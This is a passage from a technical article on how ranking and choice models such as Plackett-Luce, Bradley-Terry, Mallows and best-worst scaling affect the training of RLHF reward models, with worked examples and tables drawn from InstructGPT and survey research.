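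Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure with a small language model as the reward model. All the data came from one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 acted as the labelers. It was asked to pick a concise answer 30% of the time, which favored GPT-3.5's short responses, and an informative one 70% of the time, which favored GPT-4's longer responses. After training on pairs with one response from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. After training on choices from lists with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below 50%. The single prompt and fixed three-to-one mix make this close to a worst case, but lists can become unbalanced without anyone arranging it. If the policy gives the popular answer 80% of the time, that answer makes up about 66% of the responses in lists of four that contain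 both answers. By a theorem that Xu and colleagues prove, training on best-of-four choices then favors the unpopular answer unless at least about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

Full rankings do better in the 60–40 example. The majority ranks both versions of the popular answer at the top, and the minority ranks both at the bottom. The Plackett-Luce loss is lowest when the popular answer scores higher by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. This correctly favors the popular answer, but the gap is too large because it implies that 66.7% of people prefer that answer, rather than 60%.

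Full rankings can fail too, because duplicates help an answer when labelers rank the whole list, instead of hurting it as they do when labelers pick only the best response. Suppose the list has one version of the popular answer and four of the unpopular one, all with equal scores. The 60% of labelers who put the popular answer first each push its score up by 0.800, and the 40% who put it last each push it down by 1.283. The average push is $0.480 - 0.513 = -0.033$, so the popular answer gets a slightly lower score than its rival.

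Duplicates cause trouble only when some options have more of them than others. Yellott imagines someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing from a table with the same number of identical copies of each. The model predicts the same chance of choosing coffee in both cases. Yellott proves that among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. Language models, however, rarely produce competing answers in equal numbers.

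Pairwise training avoids the problem in the 60–40 examples, because every comparison between the two answers splits 60–40 regardless of how many versions exist. But copies can still affect the scores when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Halpern and colleagues show that the fitted scores then order responses by their average win rate against the other responses in the data, and extra copies of one rival change that average. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that adding copies of a response should leave the entire reward function unchanged, which is stricter than the traditional standard for voting rules, which protects only the winner. Developers can merge exact copies before labeling, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

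### Equal noise at every stage

Under the model, the labeler's choice between B and C after removing A is exactly as reliable as if they had seen only B and C. Responses with similar scores are hard to order, because a small gap in scores means nearly even odds. However, the model does not account for a labeler who ranks the top places carefully and then rushes the rest.

One correction is to multiply the scores at each stage by a factor that reflects how carefully the labeler chooses at that stage. If the factor is 1 for the first choice and 0.5 for the second, the chance that B beats C drops from 73.1% to 62.2%, and the order A, B, C has probability 0.414 instead of 0.486. Without the correction, a reward model trained on many such rankings would have to fit the careful first choices and the hasty second ones with the same scores. The gap between B and C would then shrink from 1 to about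 0.6, making the two responses look more similar than they are.

Economists look for this problem by fitting the model to people's top choices alone, then refitting it with the lower ranks added. If the model is right, the estimates should stay about the same, apart from sampling error. Yan and Yoo, in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, report that the estimates often change significantly. They show that careful rankings can produce this pattern if the model has the wrong noise distribution, although the usual explanation is that people rank their less preferred options incoherently. A failed test therefore shows that the model is wrong but doesn't establish that the labelers were careless.

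Language model responses may instead be hardest to order in the middle of the list, because a labeler can often spot a terrible response as easily as an excellent one. A factor that only declines from the top of the list to the bottom would not capture this. Developers with rankings of four to nine responses could test for it by training separate reward models on different parts of the rankings and comparing the score gaps, provided the responses in each part are similar enough for a fair comparison.

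### Working from the worst upward

A labeler might instead pick the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. The same formula describes this if the sign of every score is reversed, but it gives some orders different probabilities. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the order A, B, C keeps its probability of 48.6% because the scores are evenly spaced, but some other orders change. If the labeler picks from best to worst, the order C, A, B, which moves C from last to first, has a probability of 6.6%, and the order B, C, A, which moves A from first to last, has a probability of 2.9%. If the labeler picks from worst to best, these two probabilities are swapped.

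The asymmetry comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail on the high side. Large positive errors are more common than large negative ones, so a weak response is more likely to be badly overrated than a strong one is to be badly underrated. Yellott uses this to explain a theorem of Luce's. If people pick the item with the highest noisy impression as best and the one with the lowest as worst, no independent noise distribution makes both kinds of choice follow Luce's rule, unless all the items are equally good. Picking the lowest impression is the same as reversing the sign of every impression and picking the highest, but Gumbel noise with its sign reversed is no longer Gumbel. Both kinds of choice can follow the rule if only the scores change sign and the noise keeps its original shape, but then the item picked as worst is not necessarily the one with the lowest original impression.

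Ranking from the best response down or from the worst up makes no difference for a pair, because either choice gives the same label, but it affects training on longer rankings. For five responses with equal scores, the gradient of the worst-first loss pushes the first-place score up by 1.283 and the last-place score down by 0.800. With the usual best-first loss, these amounts are swapped. InstructGPT's labelers sorted responses into columns that they could fill in any order, so we can't tell from the finished rankings whether they started from the top, the bottom or both ends.

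### Several comparisons from one ranking

If each response has its own independent noise, one ranking can provide several independent comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this property in their argument in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*. In a ranking of A, B, C and D, whether A beats B depends only on the noise in A and B, and whether C beats D depends only on the noise in C and D, so the two results are independent. The results of A against B and A against C are not independent, because both depend on the noise in A. A ranking of $K$ responses can be divided into $K/2$ pairs with no response in common (rounded down if $K$ is odd), which gives $K/2$ independent comparisons under the model.

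Wang and colleagues study an algorithm that estimates how much better one of two items is by asking a person to compare them many times. The algorithm could instead show one list with $K/2$ copies of each item and read off $K/2$ independent answers. They prove that this cuts the number of questions by a factor proportional to $K$, until a single list supplies all the repetitions needed.

The saving may also be an artifact of the model, since a person is unlikely to judge each copy independently. For a list with four copies of A and four of B, where A's score is 1 higher, the model gives only an 11% chance that all four copies of A finish above all four copies of B. A real labeler who prefers A and notices that the copies are identical would rank them that way every time. The eight items would then give no more information about A and B than a single pair.

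Real lists contain different responses, so the problem is less extreme, but a labeler's tastes still link the results. Someone who likes long answers may favor the longer response in every pair. Counting each ranking as $K/2$ independent comparisons therefore likely overstates how much a developer learns about what people in general prefer. Wang and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a model of $K$-way comparisons that better suits human feedback.

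### Thurstone and Mallows models

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of noisy impressions, with normally distributed noise, in 1927, before Bradley, Terry or Luce. In the simplest version, Case V, the noise has the same variance for every item. Luce found that Case V's predictions for pairs are almost identical to those of the Choice Axiom. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) notes that normal noise gives no closed formula for choices from a set, so a developer training on longer lists would have to approximate the probabilities numerically.

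A Thurstone model can allow the noise in different responses to be correlated. If "cat" and "feline" share most of their noise, adding "feline" hardly affects the chance that "dog" comes first. This works only if the correlation differs between pairs of responses. Yellott shows that if every pair has the same correlation, the model makes the same predictions as one with independent noise, because the shared part moves all the impressions equally and doesn't change their order.

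Thurstone models can also let some labelers be noisier than others. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) multiplies every score gap by a reliability number for the labeler, which it estimates from the data. With normal noise, if a labeler of reliability 1 would order a pair correctly 84% of the time, a labeler of reliability 0.5 would order it correctly only 69% of the time. Less reliable labelers still contribute, but with less weight. A single number per labeler can't represent someone who is careful at the top of a list and careless further down.

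The Mallows model, from 1957, assumes one central ranking instead of a score for each item, and other rankings become less likely the further they are from it. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) gives the general form, in which a ranking at distance $d$ from the center has a probability proportional to $\phi^d$, where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. When $\phi$ is small, labelers' rankings are rarely far from the central one. The most familiar distance, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders.

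The table compares this version of the Mallows model with both directions of Plackett-Luce. The scores are again 2, 1 and 0, and the central ranking is A, B, C. Setting $\phi = e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ gives the central ranking the same probability in all three columns.

| Order | Plackett-Luce, best first | Plackett-Luce, worst first | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
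| B, A, C | 21.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Under the Mallows model, an error at the top of the ranking is as likely as one at the bottom. The model also ignores how much better one response is than the next. If A and B were almost equally good and C were terrible, labelers would often swap A and B but hardly ever B and C, yet the model would give both swaps the same probability. This is a serious limitation for reward models, whose scores are supposed to measure how large these differences are. Tang and Feng use a variant with a different distance to train policies directly. They let both the central ranking and $\phi$ depend on the prompt, so the model can represent labelers who agree closely on a factual question but differ widely over a poem.

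## Splitting a ranking into pairs, and the overfitting it can cause

Splitting rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, is simple, but it treats the pairs as separate evidence. Their reward model overfit when they trained it on the pairs in the most obvious way. Splitting also makes statistical estimates less accurate. The loss is usually small if the developer keeps every pair, but it can be serious otherwise.

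### InstructGPT's loss

Let $r_i$ be the reward model's score for the response that the labeler put in place $i$. The loss for a ranking of $K$ responses is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses of its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Suppose the labeler ranks four responses A, B, C, D, and the reward model has the first two the wrong way round, with scores of 1, 2, 0 and −1. To get these scores, the reward model reads the prompt with each response once, which takes four forward passes (runs of the network). The rest is subtraction:

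| Pair | Score gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 1.313 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.313 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.127 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.127 |
| B over D | 3 | 0.049 |
| C over D | 1 | 0.313 |
| Average | | 0.374 |

The one misordered pair accounts for 59% of the total. The training step then raises A's score in proportion to 0.187 and lowers the scores of B, C and D in proportion to 0.094, 0.020 and 0.073. Each number is the difference between how many responses the labeler ranked below that response and how many the reward model predicted, divided by the six pairs. A beat three responses and the model predicted 1.88, so its number is $(3-1.88)/6 = 0.187$.

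Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, prove the corresponding result for a set of items, each with its own score. At the best fit, every item's average place in the rankings equals the average place that the fitted scores predict.

This loss is symmetric between the top and bottom of a ranking. When five responses have equal scores, it pushes those scores by +0.2, +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, from first place to last. The Plackett-Luce loss instead pushes the last response down much harder than it pushes the first one up. Because of its symmetry, the split loss is the same whether the labeler works from the best response down or from the worst up.

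Ouyang and colleagues put 64 prompts in each batch and kept all the pairs from a prompt's ranking together. A batch could contain up to 2,304 pairs, if every ranking had nine responses and no ties. They updated the reward model's weights once per batch, so each ranking contributed to exactly one update.

### How much a longer ranking counts

Because the loss is averaged over the pairs in each ranking, a nine-way ranking has the same total weight as a four-way one. Each of the 36 pairs in a nine-way ranking has a weight of 1/36, while each of the six pairs in a four-way ranking has a weight of 1/6. If the researchers had weighted all pairs equally, the nine-way ranking would have counted six times as much as the four-way one.

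The best total weight for a nine-way ranking is probably between one and six times that of a four-way ranking. The longer ranking contains more information, but its pairs overlap more because each response appears in eight of them instead of three. If labelers follow the Plackett-Luce model and the responses are about equally good, the most precise estimates come from weighting each pair from a $K$-way ranking in proportion to $1/(K+1)$, which gives the nine-way ranking three times the total weight of the four-way one.

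Equal weight per ranking makes more sense when a labeler's quirks affect the whole list. Someone who misread the prompt may get most of the 36 pairs from a nine-response ranking wrong, and averaging the loss over those pairs limits their effect on training. Averaging also keeps prompts that happened to get long lists from dominating the data. The drawback is that a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four, even though the labeler had to read more than twice as many responses.

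### Overfitting in a single pass

The researchers had first tried the simpler method of shuffling the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, which scattered pairs from the same ranking through training. After a single pass over this dataset, the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of its training examples that didn't help on new ones.

In a shuffled dataset, each response takes part in up to $K-1$ separate updates. The best response in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs and wins all of them. By the later pairs, the reward model has already learned to score this text highly, so it can predict the label from having memorized the text, without having learned which qualities the labeler preferred. Ouyang and colleagues say that the reward model tended to overfit after one pass over its data, so repeating data within a pass had the same effect. They also report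 in their appendix that training for several passes quickly made the loss on held-out data worse, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

Keeping each prompt's pairs together solved the overfitting, and held-out accuracy and loss were "much improved". It also saved computation, because a nine-way ranking needs only nine forward passes, one per response. The paper compares this with 36 passes, one per pair, but processing each pair separately takes 72, because both responses in each pair have to be run.

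The paper gives no figures for the improvement, and we can't easily tell which part of the change produced it. The training set had 33,207 prompts, so one pass at 64 prompts per batch takes about 519 updates. Splitting the same rankings into pairs would produce between 199,000 and 1.2 million examples before the researchers dropped ties. If the shuffled run used batches of 64 pairs, it made between 3,100 and 18,700 updates. Shuffling would also have given long rankings up to six times the weight of short ones, unless the researchers corrected for this. Repetition is the most likely cause of the overfitting, but the number of updates and the extra weight on long rankings could each have contributed.

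The result shows that a developer with several pairs from one prompt should keep them in the same update. This applies to any dataset with several pairs per prompt, including one used for DPO, but not to a dataset with a single pair for each prompt. The result doesn't show that rankings cause more overfitting than pairs do, because both runs used the same rankings and the researchers did not train a third reward model on pairs that labelers had judged separately.

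The issue is still part of standard teaching. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook covers variants of the basic reward model, with a section on balancing multiple comparisons per prompt followed by one on a K-wise loss.

### Cycles that no ranking can contain

Putting a ranking's pairs in the same update removes the repetition, but the loss still adds up the pairs as if they were independent. For responses A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry probabilities are 73.1% for A over B, 73.1% for B over C and 88.1% for A over C. Multiplying them as independent results gives a different distribution from the Plackett-Luce model:

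| Outcome | Plackett-Luce | Three independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% | 17.3% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| A cycle | 0% | 12.7% |

The last row covers two patterns: A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reverse cycle. Each has a probability of 6.4%, although a labeler who puts the responses in order can't produce either. The problem grows quickly with the length of the list. If nine responses have equal scores, a model that treats their 36 pairs as independent assigns all the possible rankings a combined probability of only about five in a million, and the rest goes to patterns with cycles.

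Splitting a ranking into pairs does not bias the scores. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the chance that A finishes above B in a longer list is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for the two of them. The average loss on each pair is therefore lowest when the gap between the two scores is correct. The true scores get every gap right, so they also minimize the sum of the losses.

Han and Xu prove this. They also show that the estimates from all pairs converge on the true scores even as the number of items grows, as long as the scores and list lengths stay bounded and enough comparisons connect the items. Ignoring the dependence between pairs makes the estimates less precise than they could be and understates their error, so anyone who calculates error bars has to correct for that dependence.

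### Which splits are biased

Statisticians have studied the effect of keeping only some of the pairs. One option is to keep only pairs of adjacent responses. The order A, B, C, D then gives A over B, B over C and C over D, and the other three pairs seem redundant because they follow from these. With nine responses, this cuts 36 pairs to eight.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that this split gives the right answer only if all the items are equally good. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B in 73.1% of all rankings, but C comes between them in 24% of the rankings that A wins and only 11% of those that B wins. Keeping only neighbors discards a larger share of A's wins than of B's, so A wins just 69.7% of the remaining comparisons between the two. Even with unlimited rankings, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives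 score gaps of about 0.76 between A and B and 0.84 between B and C, when both should be 1.

A developer might instead keep only the first and last responses, because they contrast most clearly. The reward model then learns too large a gap between A and B, because A beats B in 86.0% of the rankings where these two take the first and last places.

| Pairs kept from each ranking of three | Share of A–B comparisons that A wins |
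|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.1% |
| First place against each of the others | 73.1% |
| Second place against third | 73.1% |
| Neighbors only | 69.7% |
| First place against last only | 86.0% |

The safe choices follow from Luce's axiom. If the labeler picks either A or B at some stage, the odds between them are the same as if they were the only options. A developer can therefore compare the response chosen at any stage with all of those left behind, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that this works for any single place and for combinations of places. For the same reason, a developer can safely keep all pairs, all pairs that involve the top $k$ places, or all pairs within the bottom $k$ places.

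The neighbors-only split breaks this rule at the first stage, where it compares the winner with the runner-up and ignores the rest. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) states the general condition. A split that compares one place with any lower place must compare it with every lower place and weight these pairs equally.

Azari Soufiani and colleagues also tested the splits on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They used a faster fitting method than maximum likelihood, but the bias comes from the choice of pairs, not the fitting method. On the simulated data, using all pairs gave estimates about as accurate as the full likelihood, and using only neighbors was clearly worse. Using only neighbors was also the worst on the sushi data, and the full likelihood did best. However, the sushi comparison favored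 the full likelihood, because the researchers treated its estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the correct answer.

Keeping all pairs also has the advantage of relying less on the Plackett-Luce model. A split can be biased only if the choice of which pairs to keep depends on how the ranking came out, and keeping every pair avoids that choice. Some splits that depend on the outcome, such as first place against all the others, are still unbiased under the Plackett-Luce model, but only because of Luce's axiom. If the noise is normal instead of Gumbel, comparing first place with all the others no longer gives the same odds as a separate comparison of two items, but the full set of pairs still does. *Computing parametric ranking models via rankbreaking* gives a general condition under which keeping all pairs is the only unbiased split for models of this kind.

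InstructGPT drops ties, which can exaggerate the gap between two responses' scores because whether they tie depends on the labeler's impressions of them. Suppose A's true score is 1 higher than B's, and the labeler calls a tie whenever the two impressions differ by less than 1. About 38% of the comparisons are then ties, and A wins 80.7% of the rest, instead of the 73.1% it would win without ties. Scores fitted to the remaining comparisons still put A above B, but with a gap of 1.43 instead of 1. This matters little for choosing the better of two responses, but more in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap determines how strongly the policy should favor one response over another.

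Khetan and Oh write that giving equal weight to all pairs from a partial ranking can lead to the wrong answer. This is compatible with the results for full rankings because, in a partial ranking, some of the pairs a developer can read off don't come from a comparison between one response and everything below it.

### What splitting costs in precision

Zhu and colleagues compared the full Plackett-Luce likelihood with InstructGPT's split in theory and in simulations. They assume that a response's reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights that training estimates. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the input to the network's last layer.

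Zhu and colleagues prove that for $n$ rankings, the error of either method is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving aside constants and a term for how certain the bound must be, so four times as many rankings halve the bound. The bound for the full likelihood also grows with $K^2$, while the bound for the split doesn't. They think this difference comes from their loose analysis of the full likelihood, not from an advantage of splitting long lists, and their other results support this.

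The clearest advantage of the full likelihood over splitting a ranking into pairs is that it is more efficient in large samples, meaning its estimates vary less from one sample to another. This follows from a classical result: if the model is correct, no comparable method has a lower variance in large samples than maximum likelihood. The split ignores the dependence between pairs, so it can at best match the full likelihood's efficiency.

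For the simulations, Zhu and colleagues drew three-dimensional features and weights at random and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both errors shrank as the sample grew. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four.

Han and Xu seem more favorable to splitting. In their simulations, the split estimates had a standard deviation "just slightly larger" than the full-likelihood estimates, and they recommend splitting as a practical alternative when a researcher needs error bars. The two papers are compatible, since a small gap can still grow with $K$.

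The gap is easy to calculate when all the true scores are equal. The table gives the precision of each split (one divided by the variance of its estimates) as a share of the full likelihood's precision. The last column weights each pair in inverse proportion to the number of responses ranked below the winner, as Khetan and Oh propose.

| Responses per ranking | All pairs, equal weight | All pairs, Khetan and Oh's weights |
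|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 9 | 87.5% | 96.8% |

A developer who splits nine-way rankings with equal weights would thus need about 14% more rankings to match the full likelihood, and 6.5% more if the rankings are four-way. These percentages change when the responses differ in quality, but the loss at these list lengths is small compared with the error from a biased split, which more data cannot correct.

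Khetan and Oh's weights help because they make the split more like the sequence of choices in the Plackett-Luce model. With equal weights, the winner of a nine-way ranking contributes eight pairs and the response in eighth place contributes only one, although each won a single choice. Khetan and Oh give each of the winner's pairs a weight of 1/8 and the last pair a weight of 1, so every choice has the same total weight. They tested these weights in simulations where users ranked their favorites from lists of 128 items. The weighted split matched the full likelihood, and equal weights did worse.

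Much of this research aims to save computation, but splitting saves little when training a reward model. Han and Xu point out that for lists of eight items, calculating the theoretical error bars takes about 720 times as much work for the full likelihood as for the split, but training a reward model doesn't require those error bars. Both losses need one forward pass per response, and the remaining arithmetic is trivial by comparison. Splitting does make ties easier to handle, since the developer can drop a tied pair and keep the rest of the ranking, while the basic Plackett-Luce formula doesn't allow ties.

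### Fixed features and ideal labelers

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's features were not fixed. Training changed the whole network, including the part that computes $\phi$. The overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues found can't arise in the same way in the simplified model, where the features are fixed. There, the loss has a single lowest value, and the theorems describe the weights that reach it. Shuffling the pairs doesn't change those weights, provided each pair still counts as much in the loss as before. A 6-billion-parameter network trained for a single pass never reaches the minimum of its loss, so the order in which it sees the pairs affects what it learns.

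The simulations were also much smaller in scale. They estimated three weights from up to 500 rankings, while InstructGPT's reward model had about 180,000 parameters for every prompt in its training set. Lower variance in large samples is weak evidence about how a method will perform on a network with far more parameters than data. The full likelihood might still do better there, or the difference might be negligible compared with the effects of the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

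The simulated labelers also followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, which favors the full likelihood. Real labelers depart from the model, and this can reverse the result. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer one answer to its rival, and the rival appears in four versions. The Plackett-Luce loss pushed the popular answer's score down slightly, which put the answers in the wrong order. On the same rankings, the less efficient split loss gets the order right. It pushes the popular answer's score up by 0.040, because that answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the four versions.

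Splitting may also be safer when labelers rank the bottom of the list carelessly. Suppose a labeler mistakenly swaps two neighbors in a ranking of five responses that the model scores equally. The swap changes the Plackett-Luce gradient for each of the two scores by 1.0 if the responses are in the last two places, but by only 0.25 if they are in the first two. The gradient of the split loss changes by the same amount in both cases. If labelers rank the best responses with care and rush the rest, the full likelihood is therefore most sensitive to the least reliable part of the ranking.

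## Partial rankings: best of K, top k, and best-worst scaling

If labelers rush the lower part of a ranking, a developer can stop asking for it. Labelers can instead pick the best response (best of K), order only the top few (top k), or mark only the best and the worst (best-worst scaling). Each kind of label has its own likelihood, so developers can train a reward model on it without inventing an order for the other responses. Decades of survey research support best-worst scaling, but most of that evidence comes from short items that people judged many times.

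### Likelihoods for partial labels

Picking the best of $K$ responses is the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model, so the likelihood of a choice is the softmax over all $K$ scores. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on the negative logarithm of this probability (the formula in their paper lacks the minus sign). On the two style tasks, 5,000 best-of-four choices were enough to train a policy that people preferred to the original model 86% to 88% of the time.

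For an ordered top $k$, the developer stops the Plackett-Luce product after $k$ stages:

$$P(\text{top } k) = \prod_{s=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r_s}}{\sum_{j=s}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

Setting $k=1$ gives best of $K$, and $k=K-1$ gives the full ranking. The responses outside the top $k$ stay in every denominator, so the loss still lowers their scores, but it does not depend on their order relative to each other. If a labeler marks the two best responses without ordering them, the developer adds the probabilities of both orders.

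The usual formula for a best-and-worst label is called the maxdiff model. It makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the best score minus the worst:

$$P(b \text{ best}, w \text{ worst}) = \frac{e^{r_b - r_w}}{\sum_{i \neq j} e^{r_i - r_j}}.$$

One way to picture it is a labeler who picks the best response by softmax on the scores and independently picks the worst by softmax on the negated scores. If both picks are the same response, the labeler makes both picks again.

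The table applies these formulas to responses A, B, C and D with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, assuming the labeler's answer agrees with the scores. The last four columns show how strongly a training step pushes each score.

| Label | Probability | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is best | 64.4% | 0.440 | +0.356 | −0.237 | −0.087 | −0.032 |
| A first, B second | 42.8% | 0.848 | +0.356 | +0.098 | −0.332 | −0.122 |
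| A best, D worst | 45.2% | 0.794 | +0.333 | −0.163 | +0.163 | −0.333 |
| Full ranking | 31.3% | 1.161 | +0.356 | +0.098 | −0.063 | −0.391 |

The best-and-worst label lowers B's score and raises C's, although the labeler expressed no opinion about either. This happens because the reward model gave B a higher probability of being picked as best than as worst, and C the reverse. When neither is picked, the loss moves their scores closer together. If the scores are right, these changes cancel out over many labels.

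The maxdiff and Bradley-Terry models put scores on different scales. For two responses with score gap $d$, maxdiff reduces to $\sigma(2d)$, so a gap of 1 means an 88.1% chance of winning, compared with 73.1% under Bradley-Terry. A developer who mixes ordinary pairs with best-and-worst labels would be fitting both scales at once. One remedy is to model the labeler as choosing in sequence, first picking the best response by softmax over the scores, then the worst of the rest by softmax over the negated scores. This version agrees with Bradley-Terry for pairs and gives the example label a probability of 42.8%.

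Splitting the label into its five pairs and using InstructGPT's loss is biased under the Plackett-Luce model, unlike the splits for best of $K$ and ordered top $k$. In the example, 45% of labels place both B and C in the middle, so the split omits the comparison between them. B wins 76.3% of the remaining comparisons with C, instead of 73.1%. Taken alone, that share would increase the estimated gap between them from 1 to 1.17.

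Best-and-worst labels do have an advantage with near-duplicates. In the earlier example with one version of the popular answer and four of its rival, the Plackett-Luce loss pushed the popular answer slightly down. With best-and-worst labels, 60% of labelers mark it best and 40% mark it worst, so at equal scores the maxdiff loss pushes it up by 0.2. If the popular answer has several versions instead, best-of-$K$ labels can favor the unpopular answer, but the maxdiff loss pushes it down by 0.2.

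### How best-worst scaling works

The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere developed best-worst scaling in the late 1980s. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, trace its roots to work by Anthony Marley and Duncan Luce in the 1960s. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health and healthcare using best-worst scaling* describes three variants, in which people compare attributes, levels of an attribute, or complete alternatives. Language researchers mostly use best-worst scaling to place many words or sentences on one scale, such as from most negative to most positive.

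The researcher deals the items into overlapping sets, usually of four, and each labeler marks the best and the worst item in a set, which settles five of its six pairs. A common design uses twice as many sets as there are items, so each item appears in eight sets, with different companions each time. The score of item $i$ is then

$$s_i = \frac{\text{times best} - \text{times worst}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

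If three people label each set, an item that appears in eight sets gets 24 judgments. If they mark it best 12 times and worst three times, it scores $(12-3)/24 = 0.375$ on a scale from −1 to 1.

The overlap saves much work compared with judging every pair. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* gives the example of 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs but need only 50 sets in its design. Researchers differ on the best set size. *Taboo language across the globe* used best-worst scaling to rate words and cites earlier work that recommends six items per set. Marking the best and worst of six items settles nine of their 15 pairs. *Discrete choice experiments* points out that marking the best and worst of three items ranks all three.

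Counting looks crude, but the maxdiff model explains why it works. The log-likelihood of all the labels is

$$\sum_i r_i \left(\text{times } i \text{ best} - \text{times } i \text{ worst}\right) - \sum_{\text{sets}} \log Z_{\text{set}},$$

where $Z_{\text{set}}$ is the denominator of the maxdiff formula for that set. Once the sets are fixed, the labels affect the fitted scores only through each item's count of best minus worst. However, the counting score ignores the $Z$ terms, which depend on the companions. A good item that happens to meet excellent rivals gets too low a score. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez note that the sets should ideally give each item a mix of strong and weak companions, but nobody knows the strengths in advance, so researchers mix the sets at random.

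### Kiritchenko and Mohammad's comparison with ratings

To compare best-worst scaling with ratings, Kiritchenko and Mohammad had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English terms were. About half were single words and half were short phrases, such as a word with "not" or "very" in front of it. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, ten workers labeled each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Both methods therefore used about 64,000 annotations, or 20 per term.

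Nobody knows the true sentiment of a term, so the researchers measured whether each method would give the same scores twice. They calculated *split-half reliability* by randomly dividing the annotations into two halves, computing scores from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. They averaged the correlation over 100 random divisions. A value of 1 means both halves put the terms in the same order.

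With all the annotations, the reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was larger with fewer annotations. For $N$ terms, ratings reached 0.95 with $10N$ annotations in each half of the data, while best-worst scaling reached it with $3N$. Best-worst scaling was also much more reliable on difficult phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", its reliability was 0.79, against 0.17 for ratings.

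The saving is smaller than it looks, because each best-worst annotation covers four terms. With $3N$ annotations, workers read each term 12 times on average, compared with ten times for the ratings. The researchers matched the number of annotations but did not measure how long the annotations took. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of another task in which best-worst scaling took about 4.5 times as long as assigning categories. At that ratio, three best-worst annotations would take as long as 13.5 ratings, and the advantage over ten ratings would disappear.

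Split-half reliability also misses errors that both halves share. In this experiment, both halves contained the same sets, so a term grouped with unusually strong terms got too low a score in both. Even so, this kind of error seems unlikely to explain the difference between 0.79 and 0.17 on difficult phrases.

### Later evidence on longer texts and full rankings

Reliability is lower for whole sentences, though the studies also used fewer labels. Mohammad and Bravo-Marquez found split-half reliabilities from 0.78 for anger to 0.88 for joy in tweets, with three workers per set. In *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) asked workers which pairs of sentences were closest and furthest apart in meaning. They found a reliability of 0.84 for 5,500 sentence pairs in 11,000 sets of four, with two workers per set.

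Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) studied a task closer to preference labeling, judging news summaries, in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They showed workers an article with four summaries, each from a different model. Workers either rated how faithful each summary was to the facts in the article or marked the most and least faithful. The study used 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with three workers per article. The table gives the agreement between workers on individual summaries, measured by Krippendorff's $\alpha$ (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), and the split-half reliability of the scores for the four models.

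| Method | CNN/DailyMail: summaries | CNN/DailyMail: models | XSum: summaries | XSum: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 5 points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

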